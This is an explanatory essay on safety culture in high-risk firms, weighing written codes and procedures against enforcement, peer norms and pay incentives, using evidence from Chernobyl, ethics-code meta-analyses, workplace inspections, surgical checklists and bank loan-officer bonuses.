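# Safety culture in high-risk firms: do incentives and peer norms matter more than written rules?

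## What safety culture is, and what "matters more" could mean

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as output or cost. The term is used mostly for firms whose failures can harm many people at once, such as airlines, nuclear operators, refineries, banks and, more recently, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Written rules, pay and promotion, and colleagues' views about which rules deserve respect all influence how staff at these firms behave. Much of the research on safety culture is about how staff choose when these influences conflict.

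### Where the idea came from

The term "safety culture" comes from the Chernobyl accident. On 26 April 1986, an electrical test at the Soviet plant ended in an accident that destroyed its fourth reactor. That August, Soviet engineers explained the accident at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. INSAG, a group of experts who advise the agency, wrote up the conclusions in a week. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) attributes the disaster to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules" and says that features of the reactor amplified their effects. INSAG wanted better-reviewed procedures, supplemented by a "nuclear safety culture" and, where necessary, discipline, but it left the meaning of "nuclear safety culture" open.

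*Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defines the term as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and in individuals, that give nuclear safety the attention its significance warrants, "as an overriding priority". By that definition, only a good plant has a safety culture. The neutral sense, in which every organisation has one and some are poor, is more useful for comparing firms. INSAG expected managers to respond to its requirements with "But this is what we do already", so it added questions to test that claim, such as whether staff follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available, and whether their peers respect a good safety attitude. It also wanted incentives at power plants to depend on safety performance as well as output.

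INSAG later withdrew several of the violations it had attributed to the Chernobyl operators, in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which draws on the work of two later Soviet commissions. According to the 1986 account, the operators broke a ban on running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such ban existed. No document forbade running all eight main pumps together either, though the flow through some of them was over the limit, and the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system. The reactor's design fell well short of the Soviet standards of its time, but the authorities had approved it anyway. Many requirements of a safety culture "seem to have existed in regulations, but these were not enforced". The accident that gave safety culture its name is therefore a poorer example of staff ignoring good rules than it first looked, because some rules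 were missing and others were not enforced. INSAG still faulted the operators, above all for changing the test procedure on the spot when the reactor would not reach the planned power.

Research on factories had started earlier. In 1980 Dov Zohar, of the Technion in Israel, published a 40-item questionnaire on how much safe conduct counted in people's jobs, and tried it in 20 Israeli industrial firms. Workers in the same company tended to agree, and companies with higher scores tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged effective. A company's score depended most on what workers believed management thought about safety and how relevant they thought safety was to production. Zohar called these shared perceptions safety climate.

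### Culture and climate, codes and procedures

Safety climate is what staff say, usually in a survey, about the priority that safety really has where they work. Safety culture is what underlies those answers. *Assessing the state of organizational safety* (Mearns and Flin, 1999) called climate a "snapshot" and culture a more enduring trait. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), by a committee of American scientific advisers, relies on a three-layer scheme by the organisational theorist Edgar Schein that makes the difference easy to see. The top layer is what a visitor can observe, including how the organisation rewards and punishes people. The middle layer is the beliefs and values that the organisation professes, including its written policies. The bottom layer is assumptions so familiar that members cannot readily put them into words.

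Questionnaires work poorly for things people cannot put into words, so the committee holds that surveys capture only the surface of a culture at one moment. Researchers still mostly use surveys. According to a review from the National Safety Council, an American safety organisation, most work on assessing or improving safety culture has actually dealt with safety climate.

There is no settled definition of culture itself. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, lists definitions ranging from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic", and Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell (2025) think the survival of such a disputed concept raises critical questions for their field. The National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* treats the disagreement as less serious because the rival lists of elements overlap considerably.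 The dispute matters less for the study of conduct, because one can ask why a mechanic skips a check without first agreeing on what a culture is.

Written rules also come in different kinds. A code of conduct states the behaviour a firm expects, such as reporting errors and putting safety before the schedule. An operating procedure gives the steps of a job in order, such as closing a valve, testing for gas and then opening the vessel. An inspector can see whether somebody tested for gas, but people can argue about whether almost any decision put safety first. INSAG wanted nuclear plants to have a hierarchy of documents, from policy directives down to detailed working procedures.

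The dangers differ too. Personal safety means preventing injuries to individuals, such as those from falls, while process safety means preventing rare large failures, such as explosions and meltdowns. A refinery can do well at one and badly at the other, because handrails and hard hats don't stop a corroded pipe from failing.

### A decision rule for shortcuts

A simple decision rule helps to sort out what acts on a worker. A worker takes a shortcut when:

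> gain in pay or standing > (chance of being caught × penalty) + colleagues' disapproval + the worker's own concern about harm

Incentives appear on both sides. An output bonus raises the gain from a breach, while a fine or a dismissal is a penalty. Enforcement, which means detecting breaches and attaching consequences to them, sets the chance of being caught and the penalty. Colleagues' disapproval represents peer norms, meaning what colleagues do and approve of. This disapproval can be negative, meaning that colleagues approve of the breach, as on a crew that laughs at the one person who clips on a harness.

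Economists have a formal version. Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, model people who choose whether to do something that benefits others at a cost *c* to themselves; in a firm, this might be working properly instead of shirking. Rearranged, their model has a person do it when

> *ve* + *y* + *μΔ* > *c*

Here *ve* is the person's own motivation, where *v* is how much they care and *e* is the weight they put on the good the act does. The term *y* is the reward for doing the act or the penalty for not doing it. The term *μΔ* is esteem, where *Δ* is the difference between what others think of people who do the act and of people who do not, and *μ* is the importance of that opinion. The cost *c* corresponds to the gain from the shortcut.

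In an example with invented figures, a technician is deciding whether to skip a second check on a valve. Skipping it would finish the job on time and protect $60 of bonus. The line manager, who directs and assesses the technician, notices one skipped check in twenty, and being caught costs the technician $400, so the expected penalty is $20. The technician would also pay $10 to avoid colleagues' disapproval and $15 to avoid worrying about the skipped check. These deterrents total $45, which is less than $60, so the technician skips the check. The firm then issues a written rule that makes the check compulsory.

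| What else happens | Gain | Chance × penalty | Disapproval | Own concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 60 > 45, skips |
| The line manager catches one in ten | 60 | 40 | 10 | 15 | 60 < 65, checks |
| Colleagues start to object | 60 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 60 < 65, checks |
| Training shows what the check prevents | 60 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 60 < 65, checks |
| The firm puts less bonus at stake | 40 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 40 < 45, checks |

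A written rule changes the outcome only by changing one of the terms. The outcome also depends a good deal on the starting point. If the bonus at stake were $100, any two of closer inspection, objecting colleagues and training would bring the total only to $85, so the technician would do the check only if all three were in place.

Experiments suggest that the last term has to include more than concern about harm. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, told online participants that the rule was to wait at a red light on their screen. Waiting cost them about half their earnings, jumping the light hurt nobody, and nobody punished it. Between 55 and 70% waited. Some did so because they expected others to wait or to approve of waiting, which counts as a peer norm even when someone is alone at a screen. But roughly a fifth to a quarter chose to wait whatever other people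 did or thought. These people give a rule some weight simply because it is a rule. That share may not hold in a refinery, where workers weigh the rule against a bonus every day.

The terms of the decision rule also affect one another. Bénabou and Tirole show that if those in charge know better than the staff how people generally behave, the staff may take a heavy penalty as a sign that few would comply willingly, which reduces the shame of not complying. Where staff are unsure how much harm a shortcut does, the same penalty suggests that the harm is serious and strengthens their concern. INSAG warned in 1991 against sanctions that encourage people to conceal errors. A firm that imposes such sanctions raises the penalty but lowers the chance of catching anyone.

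All this assumes that workers know they have a choice, but people often do not realise they are breaking a rule. At Chernobyl the regulations required the equivalent of at least 30 control rods to stay in the core. The equipment that calculated this reserve was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. According to the 1986 report, the computer clearly warned the operators just before the test, but by 1992 INSAG doubted whether the control room had any effective display. The operators also did not understand that pulling out the rods made the reactor more prone to run away, so they could not consider that danger when deciding what to do.

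Habit also keeps people from noticing breaches. Zohar (2016), in *Measuring and Improving Safety Climate in Different Industries*, reports that in 413 high-risk workgroups only 66% of observed behaviour was safety-oriented by the companies' own rules. Many of the shortcuts had probably become the ordinary way to do the job, since it is unlikely that people weighed gains against penalties every time they took one. Researchers call this gradual acceptance normalisation of deviance. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers and managers had grown used to damaged seals before the fatal launch in 1986.

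Routine can also help people follow a rule. Hoeft and coauthors (2025) draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that a legal norm simplifies a decision, because without one people may weigh all their reasons for and against an act. A pilot who runs through a checklist before every flight is probably not comparing a bonus with a fine. The decision rule therefore describes deliberate shortcuts but is a weak guide to drift and routine.

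### Three meanings of "matters more"

The claim that incentives and peer norms matter more than written rules can mean that they explain more of the difference in safety between workplaces. Suppose the law requires every refinery in a country to have the same written procedures. The procedures then explain none of the difference in safety between refineries, while pay and crew norms, which vary, may explain a lot. Abolishing the procedures might still make every refinery more dangerous, but comparing the refineries couldn't show this because they all have the same procedures.

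The claim can also mean that changing incentives or norms, with everything else held constant, has a larger effect than changing written rules. Experiments can test that, but the answer depends on the size of the change. Gächter and colleagues tested whether participants would obey a rule to wait at a red light. In one series of trials, jumping the light also cancelled a donation to charity, and 61% waited. When they added a 10% chance of losing all one's earnings for jumping the light, 62% waited. With a 90% chance, 78% did. In other trials participants watched peers obey or break the rule, and the share who waited varied from 57 to 81% depending on what they saw. The 24-point difference in the peer trials can't be compared directly with the 16-point difference between the two penalties, because seeing many peers break the rule and facing a near-certain fine are not equal changes on any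 common scale. More than half of the participants also waited when there was no penalty, no donation and no peers to watch, so most of the compliance was present before any of these were added.

"Matters more" could also describe the influence that the others depend on, and in that sense written rules look much stronger. A line manager cannot enforce a procedure that does not exist, and colleagues need some shared idea of the right way to do a job before they can disapprove of the wrong one. A rule can supply that idea. Nearly 80% of the onlookers in the traffic-light experiments rated waiting as very socially appropriate, although the rule served no purpose. When a peer norm has grown out of a written rule in this way, comparing the two attributes the rule's effect to the norm.

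Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found a similar chain, in which the climate of the whole company affected safety behaviour only through the climate of the worker's own group. A comparison that held group climate constant would show no effect from the company, even if its policies had shaped every group. The same procedure can therefore explain no difference between plants, achieve little when a firm adds it alone, and still be essential to the plant.

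### Measuring safety when accidents are rare

Whichever meaning of "matters more" a researcher has in mind, the most serious accidents are too rare to show which practices work. Suppose a plant has a serious accident on average once in 1,000 years of operation, and a researcher follows 50 plants for ten years. Half of the plants have adopted a practice that halves the risk. The researcher should expect about 0.4 accidents in total and has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none, so the accident counts could not distinguish an excellent practice from a useless one.

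So researchers measure something more common and hope that it rises and falls with the danger they care about. Zohar's 1980 survey used inspectors' opinions of safety programmes. *A group-level model of safety climate* (Zohar, 2000) used "microaccidents", or minor injuries, in 53 work groups at a single manufacturing company. *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* relates climate to the injury rate over the six months after the survey. For nuclear plants, INSAG suggested measuring unplanned shutdowns, the backlog of work orders and the time safety systems are out of action. For banks, researchers usually use records of misconduct.

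These substitutes, or proxies, differ in how closely they relate to a large failure. Minor injuries mostly reflect personal safety, and a firm that punishes people for getting hurt may get fewer reports instead of fewer injuries. An inspector who rates a safety programme may be rating its paperwork. INSAG's count of idle safety systems is closer to a measure of process safety, though it too depends on honest records. Survey results depend on who answers. The National Academies give response rates of 30% in 2022 and 37% in 2023 for the aviation safety office of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator.

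Correlations between such measures are common but hard to interpret. A prosperous plant can afford good maintenance, enough staff and patient line managers, so its climate scores and injury record may both look good even if climate does nothing for safety. Strict rules can accompany bad records because firms tighten them after an accident, and a recent accident can also affect how staff answer a survey. Counting only injuries that happen after the survey helps with the order of events but doesn't account for the plant's prosperity. Random assignment addresses both problems, but an experiment on a factory floor has to count skipped checks or cut fingers because researchers can't keep it running until there is an explosion.

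## Written codes and procedures, and what enforcement adds

The accounting firm KPMG found that 87% of the world's 200 largest companies had a code of conduct in 2008. Decades of research have produced widely varying results on whether these codes change what staff do. Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, cites a tally of 79 studies that he and Mark Schwartz had made a year earlier. About 35% of the studies found that codes work, 16% found a weak relation, 33% found no statistically significant relation, 14% had mixed results, and one study found that a code could make things worse.

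A tally like this counts a survey of one sales team as much as a study of hundreds of firms. A meta-analysis pools the effect sizes and gives larger samples more weight. The best-known one on this subject, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), combined 136 samples containing 43,914 employees and students to find what correlates with unethical choices at work. Having a code had no detectable relationship with unethical behaviour, but enforcing one correlated with less of it (about −0.25), which corresponds to about 6% of the differences between people.

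They also put the predictors into a joint model, which estimates the effect of each one while holding the others constant. In that model, having a code was associated with slightly more unethical behaviour. This is weak evidence that codes do harm, because holding enforcement and climate constant excludes any benefit a code has through strengthening them, and some firms write a code in response to a recent scandal.

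The size of the enforcement effect is less certain than its direction. *Rotten Apples, Bad Barrels and Sticky Situations* (Barends, Capezio and colleagues, 2019), a review for the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, lists values of 0.07 for having a code and 0.41 for enforcing it. The reviewers do not say which of the meta-analysis's estimates these are, but they draw the same conclusion from them, that a code on its own does very little and enforcement has a moderate effect.

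An earlier meta-analysis was more favourable to codes. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, found that codes had a positive and statistically significant effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top management. "Significant" here means only that the effect is probably not zero, so it could still be small. She also counted ethical judgements and intentions alongside conduct, and someone who has just read a code may condemn a hypothetical bribe without being more likely to refuse a real one. Both results are consistent with codes having a small average benefit that varies a lot between firms.

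### Codes with and without management behind them

*Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011) tested several factors that might make some codes more useful than others. Together they explained 32% of the differences in observed misconduct, while having a code explained very little by itself. According to the 2009 version, the study surveyed 2,390 people at American organisations with more than 200 employees. They reported how often in the past year they had seen or known first-hand of 15 kinds of misconduct, such as making false promises to customers. They also reported whether their organisation had a code, how many subjects it covered, how the organisation communicated it and how managers behaved. Kaptein then added these factors to a statistical model one step at a time.

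| Added at this step | Differences in misconduct explained so far |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, location and rank | 0.5% |
| Whether there is a code | 2.4% |
| How often the firm communicates it | 5.1% |
| How clear and useful the communication is | 16.0% |
| How many subjects the code covers | 17.7% |
| How senior and local managers treat it | 30.9% |
| Combinations of these factors | 32.5% |

The table does not reliably rank the factors, because the size of each step depends on the order in which they were entered. The number of subjects in the code adds less than 2 percentage points when entered fifth, but it added more than 10 when Kaptein entered it straight after the existence of a code. Firms whose codes cover many subjects also tend to communicate them well, and the overlap between these two factors is counted under whichever is entered first.

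Ratings of managers have the strongest relation with misconduct in the full model, and the relation is stronger for line managers and others in the respondent's own unit than for senior managers. Some of this is probably due to overlap between the two measures. The survey asked whether managers would ever authorise unethical conduct to meet business goals, and its count of misconduct included misconduct by managers, so a respondent who had watched a manager falsify a report would score the firm badly on both.

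Among respondents who gave poor ratings to both senior and local managers, nothing else about the code had a significant relation with misconduct, including the number of subjects it covered and the quality of the training. This group is smaller than the full sample, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect, but the pattern is what one would expect if staff look to their managers to learn whether a code is serious.

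Like the meta-analysis, Kaptein's full model links having a code with slightly more misconduct. He suggests that firms may adopt codes in response to trouble, and that a code may teach staff to recognise misconduct they would otherwise overlook. The method is also unclear. Kaptein writes that he excluded people without a code from the analyses of the other factors, since they could not rate a code they did not have. That would leave nobody to compare with those who had one. Yet the number of people in his models is the same at every step, although 29% of the respondents reported no code. I would therefore put little weight on the positive sign.

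### Stated and enforced rules

A stated rule is one a firm has written down, and an enforced rule is one whose breach someone is likely to notice and act on. The same written rule can be enforced on the day shift, when the plant manager walks the floor, but only stated on the night shift. All published commitments, including AI developers' safety frameworks, start out as stated rules.

The standard example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. It had a 64-page code of ethics, but its directors waived parts of the code so that the chief financial officer could profit from transactions with the company. Schell-Busey considers it debatable whether the waiver led to the later crimes. The waiver does suggest that the code had some force, since the directors would have had no need to waive a rule that everyone ignored. The arrangement came before the board because of the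 rule against conflicts of interest, and the board approved it. Enron lacked anyone with both the power and the will to hold senior people to the rule.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires public companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior financial officers and whether they have waived it for senior management. The law enforces only disclosure, so a company can still have a weak code or grant a waiver if it does so publicly.

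People seem to assume that a rule is weakly enforced until they learn otherwise. *Good apples in good barrels* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants received a code of conduct and could then earn extra money by behaving unethically. Those who knew about the code but had no information on enforcement viewed it much as they would have if they had seen weak enforcement. A firm that issues a code but says nothing about breaches may therefore benefit from it about as much as a firm that visibly tolerates them.

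Strict enforcement reduced unethical behaviour in the same experiment, but only among the more conscientious participants. That is odd if enforcement works purely through fear, because a penalty is as bad for a careless person as for a careful one. An accompanying survey of working adults suggests why. Among conscientious people, enforcement went with more attention to what others consider wrong, and that attention accounted for the link between enforcement and better behaviour. In terms of the decision rule for shortcuts, enforcement raised the expected penalty and also informed people about disapproval. The stakes in a laboratory are small, however, and the prospect of dismissal might well deter people who are indifferent to disapproval.

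A company's stated values reveal little about the company. For *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) read the websites of the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 share index. They found that 85% had a section on the company's values, and about 70% advertised integrity. They found no significant correlation between a company's performance and how often or how prominently it displayed its values. They suggest that values are so easy to claim that everybody claims them. In an earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), they also report that advertised values did not correlate with those held by employees or even managers.

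They then turned to employee surveys from more than 1,000 American firms, which asked whether managers kept their word and acted ethically. These answers did correlate with performance. A firm one standard deviation higher on perceived integrity was 0.19 standard deviations higher on Tobin's Q, which compares a firm's market value with the cost of its assets, and 0.09 higher on profitability. Contented employees may rate everything highly, so the economists also adjusted for answers to unrelated questions, such as whether people could be themselves at work, and the correlation remained. This doesn't show that integrity causes success, since managers find it easier to keep promises in a good year. The surveys were also compared with financial performance rather than safety.

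### When the norm is to follow the rule

Among the relevant factors in the Kish-Gephart analysis, unethical behaviour correlated most strongly with what researchers call a principled climate, in which people follow rules that protect others. The correlation was about −0.52, equivalent to some 27% of the differences between people in such behaviour, and was larger than those for codes or enforcement.

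Climate describes how people at work behave and what they expect of each other, and the norm in question here is to follow written rules, so this does not clearly favor peer norms over rules. Suppose two refineries have the same permit system for welding near fuel. At one, welders won't start until somebody has tested the air and signed the permit, and they think badly of anyone who starts sooner. At the other, the shift leader signs a stack of blank permits in advance. Colleagues account for the difference between the refineries, but the welders at the safer one are upholding a written rule.

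So comparing the −0.52 with the −0.25 for enforcement does not separate the effect of norms from that of rules. Enforcement presumably also helps to produce a principled climate, because people who see the firm act on breaches learn that the rules apply in practice. Part of the −0.52 may therefore be due to enforcement.

The figure may also be inflated, because people judge a climate partly by the misconduct they have seen. Barends and colleagues list an older meta-analysis, by Martin and Cullen (2006), with much smaller correlations. Dysfunctional behaviour correlated at −0.17 with climates that stress company rules, −0.15 with climates that stress laws and professional codes, and 0.22 with climates of self-interest. The directions agree with the later analysis, but −0.17 corresponds to only about 3% of the differences in behaviour between people.

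Guiso and colleagues argue that firms need norms as well as rules because small lapses are hard to prove. In a company known for excellent customer care, for example, each employee is tempted to save a little effort, and the company can hardly prove that service was slightly below standard. A legal penalty needs evidence that would stand up in court, but colleagues who see the lapse can make the person unwelcome the same day. They add that such a norm has to be coarse enough for everyone to tell when somebody has broken it, and that the people at the top have to follow it too.

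Much safety work is hard for an inspector to check. An inspector can find out whether a mechanic signed for a wing inspection, but may never find out that the mechanic spent four minutes on it instead of ten, which a mechanic at the next bench can see. A written procedure helps by making the norm simple enough for colleagues to use, because "we always take the panel off" is easier to defend than "we look carefully".

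### Reminding people to be honest

Reminding people of their standards just before they act costs less than enforcement. Barends and colleagues describe a 2017 meta-analysis by Belle and Cantarelli, in which moral reminders, such as showing participants a code of ethics, reduced unethical behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations across 15 experiments with 1,492 people. Monitoring reduced it by 0.84 standard deviations across 19 experiments with 2,575 people. Most participants across all the experiments in the meta-analysis were students, and Belle and Cantarelli did not assess the quality of the experiments.

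Two of the most famous results on reminders later failed to hold up. In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely asked people to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books from their school days, then paid them for the number puzzles they claimed to have solved. Among those who could cheat, people who had recalled the commandments claimed 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who had recalled books. Ten years later, Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment at 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants, following a plan fixed in advance. In the main analysis, those who had recalled the commandments and could cheat claimed 0.11 more puzzles, a difference that chance could easily produce.

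The other result, reported by Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman in 2012, was that people were more honest on a form when they signed the declaration of honesty at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Part of the evidence came from a car insurer whose customers reported how far they had driven. The idea appealed to governments and firms because moving a signature line costs nothing. In 2020 the same researchers, working with others, reported that they could not reproduce the effect. The next year the behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

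I would therefore discount the 0.43 heavily, though it is hard to say by how much without going through all 15 experiments. The monitoring figure comes from the same collection and deserves some discount too, but it has better support from outside the laboratory. For firms, this most clearly weakens the case for having staff click a box each year to confirm that they have read the code. The experiments are less relevant to a briefing before a dangerous job, which may tell people something they didn't know.

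### Exams and checklists

The best evidence in favour of written rules comes from cases where people had to learn or use them. Investment advisers in the United States must pass a qualifying exam, and in 2010 one such exam shifted part of its coverage from rules and ethics to technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) compared advisers who had passed different versions but worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had taken the version with more rules and ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

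The comparison is especially useful because it stays within one office, where the advisers presumably faced much the same bonuses, managers and colleagues. Advisers who had taken the older exam were also more likely to leave firms caught up in scandals, and the researchers conclude that the exam affected what advisers saw as acceptable conduct, as well as their knowledge of particular rules. A quarter is a large effect for some extra pages in a study guide, but the advisers entered the profession at different times, around a financial crisis, and no adjustment can fully rule out that this shaped them. The exam was also an enforced requirement, since nobody could get the qualification without learning the material.

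Surgery provides a test of a procedure rather than a code. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, check that the patient has had antibiotics and count the sponges. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tried it at eight hospitals around the world, with nearly 8,000 patients. Deaths fell from 1.5% before the checklist to 0.8% after, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

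Urbach and colleagues (2014) then did a much larger study in Ontario, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced a surgical checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

Several things could explain why the two results differ. The 2009 study had no separate control group, and its hospitals had volunteered and knew that researchers were watching, so it may have overstated the benefit. Ontario's hospitals also started with lower death rates, so they had less room to improve. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a leading figure in patient safety, argued in a commentary on the Ontario study that the teams had most likely not really used the checklist. The province made hospitals publish how often they used it, and they reported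 doing so in almost every operation, but a nurse can tick all 19 boxes in a few seconds without the team going through the checks.

If Leape is right, Ontario enforced the record of the procedure but not the procedure itself, which remained only a stated rule. A randomised study in Norway gives his view some support. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist into surgical departments at two hospitals in random order, with training for the staff, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. The study covered only two hospitals, but the random order makes it much harder to attribute the improvement to a general trend.

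### Inspections and penalties

California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Both groups had the same rules, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of enforcement. After the inspections, injuries at the inspected workplaces were 9.4% lower and the cost of injuries was 26% lower. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

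The 26% fall in cost is unlikely to be the result of inspected firms hiding injuries, because minor injuries are the easiest to hide and cost the least. The finding is among the most solid in this field, though it concerns personal safety, not process safety.

Inspectors can visit only a small fraction of workplaces, so much of the effect of enforcement depends on what other employers hear about it. From 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued press releases about penalties above a certain amount, usually $40,000. Johnson (2020) compared what happened after penalties just above and just below the cut-off. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had about 73% fewer violations. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. The rules and fines had not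 changed, but nearby employers had learned that the agency enforced the rules and would embarrass those who broke them.

Weak enforcement can be worse than none. In experiments by Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), participants played managers in an industry that had agreed to run expensive equipment to clean its smoke. Those who faced a small chance of inspection and a modest fine kept to the agreement less than those who faced no penalty. Participants who faced no penalty tended to see the choice as an ethical one. The threat of a fine made people more likely to see it as a business decision, and the fine was too small to give them much financial reason to comply.

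Under the decision rule, a fine can reduce deterrence if it weakens a technician's own concern about harm. Suppose that concern is worth $15 and a new fine adds an expected penalty of $5. If the fine leads the technician to treat the matter as a question of cost, and the concern shrinks to $5, total deterrence falls from $15 to $10. An expected penalty of $40 would more than make up for the loss.

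How a manager explains a penalty may also matter. Barends and colleagues describe two randomised experiments in which sanctions worked less well when leaders justified them as a way to deter rule-breaking. The usual interpretation is that people take this justification as a sign of distrust and feel less obliged to comply. The California inspections still worked, perhaps because employers there had faced fines for decades and had long seen them as the price of safety violations.

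Following the criminologist John Braithwaite, Schell-Busey proposes that regulators begin with persuasion and keep sanctions for those who do not respond. This avoids attaching a token fine to every rule, but it depends on regulators actually imposing a heavy penalty in the end, and on someone checking often enough to know who has not responded.

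## Pay, targets and promotion

Many firms pay staff for work that competes with safety checks for time, and promote the people who do the most of it, although few pay staff to skip the checks.

### Paying for what can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when the employer could measure some of what they do. They argue that most jobs contain several tasks, and pay for one draws attention away from the others. In their example, critics of tying teachers' pay to test scores expect teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing.

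In one version of the model, a worker divides attention between care, which the employer cannot measure, and output, which the employer can measure with some error. The employer pays

> wage = *β* + *αx*

where *β* is a fixed salary, *x* is measured output and *α* is the bonus rate. The worker doesn't mind working up to some limit, so a salary alone gets a fair amount of work done. An hour of care is also exactly as tiring as an hour of output. If *α* is zero, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and will split the time as the employer asks. If *α* is above zero, however slightly, moving an hour from care to output earns the worker something and costs nothing, so care falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the job is worthless without care, the best bonus rate is zero, even for a worker who is indifferent to risk.

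Suppose a refinery technician has 40 hours a week and, on a salary, spends 30 of them on output and 10 on care, such as looking for leaks. Under these assumptions a bonus of $1 per hour of output would move all ten hours. That is too extreme for most people, who take some pride in careful work. So let the next hour of care be worth 20 − 2*c* dollars to the technician, where *c* is the number of hours already spent on it. The first hour is then worth about $20 and the tenth almost nothing. The technician moves time to output until the bonus equals the value of the next hour of care, which gives

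> *c* = (20 + *a* − *b*) / 2

Here *b* is the bonus per hour of output, and *a* is the added reward per hour of care, from colleagues' approval or from pay for care itself. Care can't fall below zero. The figures are invented.

| Situation | *b* | *a* | Hours of care | Hours of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | $0 | $0 | 10 | 30 |
| Small output bonus | $6 | $0 | 7 | 33 |
| Large output bonus | $20 | $0 | 0 | 40 |
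| Large bonus, colleagues respect care | $20 | $8 | 4 | 36 |
| Large bonus, firm also pays for care | $20 | $12 | 6 | 34 |
| Very large bonus, colleagues respect care | $30 | $8 | 0 | 40 |

Care stays above zero only while the bonus is less than $20 plus *a*, so pride and approval raise the limit on the output bonus the firm can offer before care disappears. A dollar paid for care has the same effect as a dollar's worth of approval, but paying for care requires measuring it, and the problem arose because nobody could measure care.

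Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out the best bonus when the tasks compete only partly. If the employer can measure output without error, the formula reduces to

> *α* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (care lost per extra hour of output)

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what another hour of output and another hour of care are worth to the employer. If an hour of output is worth $30, an hour of care is worth $50, and each extra hour of output displaces half an hour of care, the best bonus is $5 an hour. If it displaces 36 minutes of care, the best bonus is nothing.

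Employers can also give the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable ones to another, which is an argument for having safety inspectors who earn a fixed salary and do no production work. Another option is to restrict how employees spend their time, and the model implies that employers should do this most where performance is hardest to measure. In this theory, written rules can therefore substitute for incentives. A rule that forbids a competing activity is more useful than one that demands care, because a manager can more easily see a technician doing a second job than failing to look for leaks.

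### Loan officers paid by volume

Lending is a good place to test the model because banks record every application and bad loans often show up within a year. A loan officer has "hard" information about a borrower, such as credit scores and accounts, which anybody at the bank can check, and "soft" information, such as the impression left by a vague answer about a lost customer in an interview. Head office can't tell whether the officer used the soft information.

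Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a pilot scheme at one of the largest American banks. The bank wanted loan officers to go out and find new customers, so in 2005 its New England division moved about half of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the total value of an officer's loans, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of decisions. Officers could take part only if reviewers found no more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory.

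The number and quality of applications stayed about the same, but the officers made 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. About 17% of their loans were for more than the customer had asked for, compared with roughly 3.5% among officers on a salary. The default rate (the share of loans at least 90 days overdue within a year) rose by 1.2 percentage points from 4.3%.

The new loans looked no worse on paper. Officers on the bonus gave credit scores nearly twice as much weight as before, and their own risk ratings no longer had a detectable effect on what they approved. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that they were ignoring bad signs that did not appear in the file. This is close to what the two-task model predicts. It may also explain why the 5% limit on unsatisfactory approvals did not protect the bank, since someone reviewing a file afterwards sees mostly hard information. The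 bank's statistical model for predicting defaults also stopped working on these loans. Early in 2006 its risk managers advised ending the scheme, and everyone went back to a salary.

The bank chose officers for the pilot whose personnel records happened to be in one of two computer systems left over from a merger, and officers could not switch groups. Although this assignment was not random, the two groups had similar applications and made similar loans in the year before the pilot, so the comparison is nearly as good as a random one. But the pilot changed two things at once, because the bank both told officers to look for business and paid them for it.

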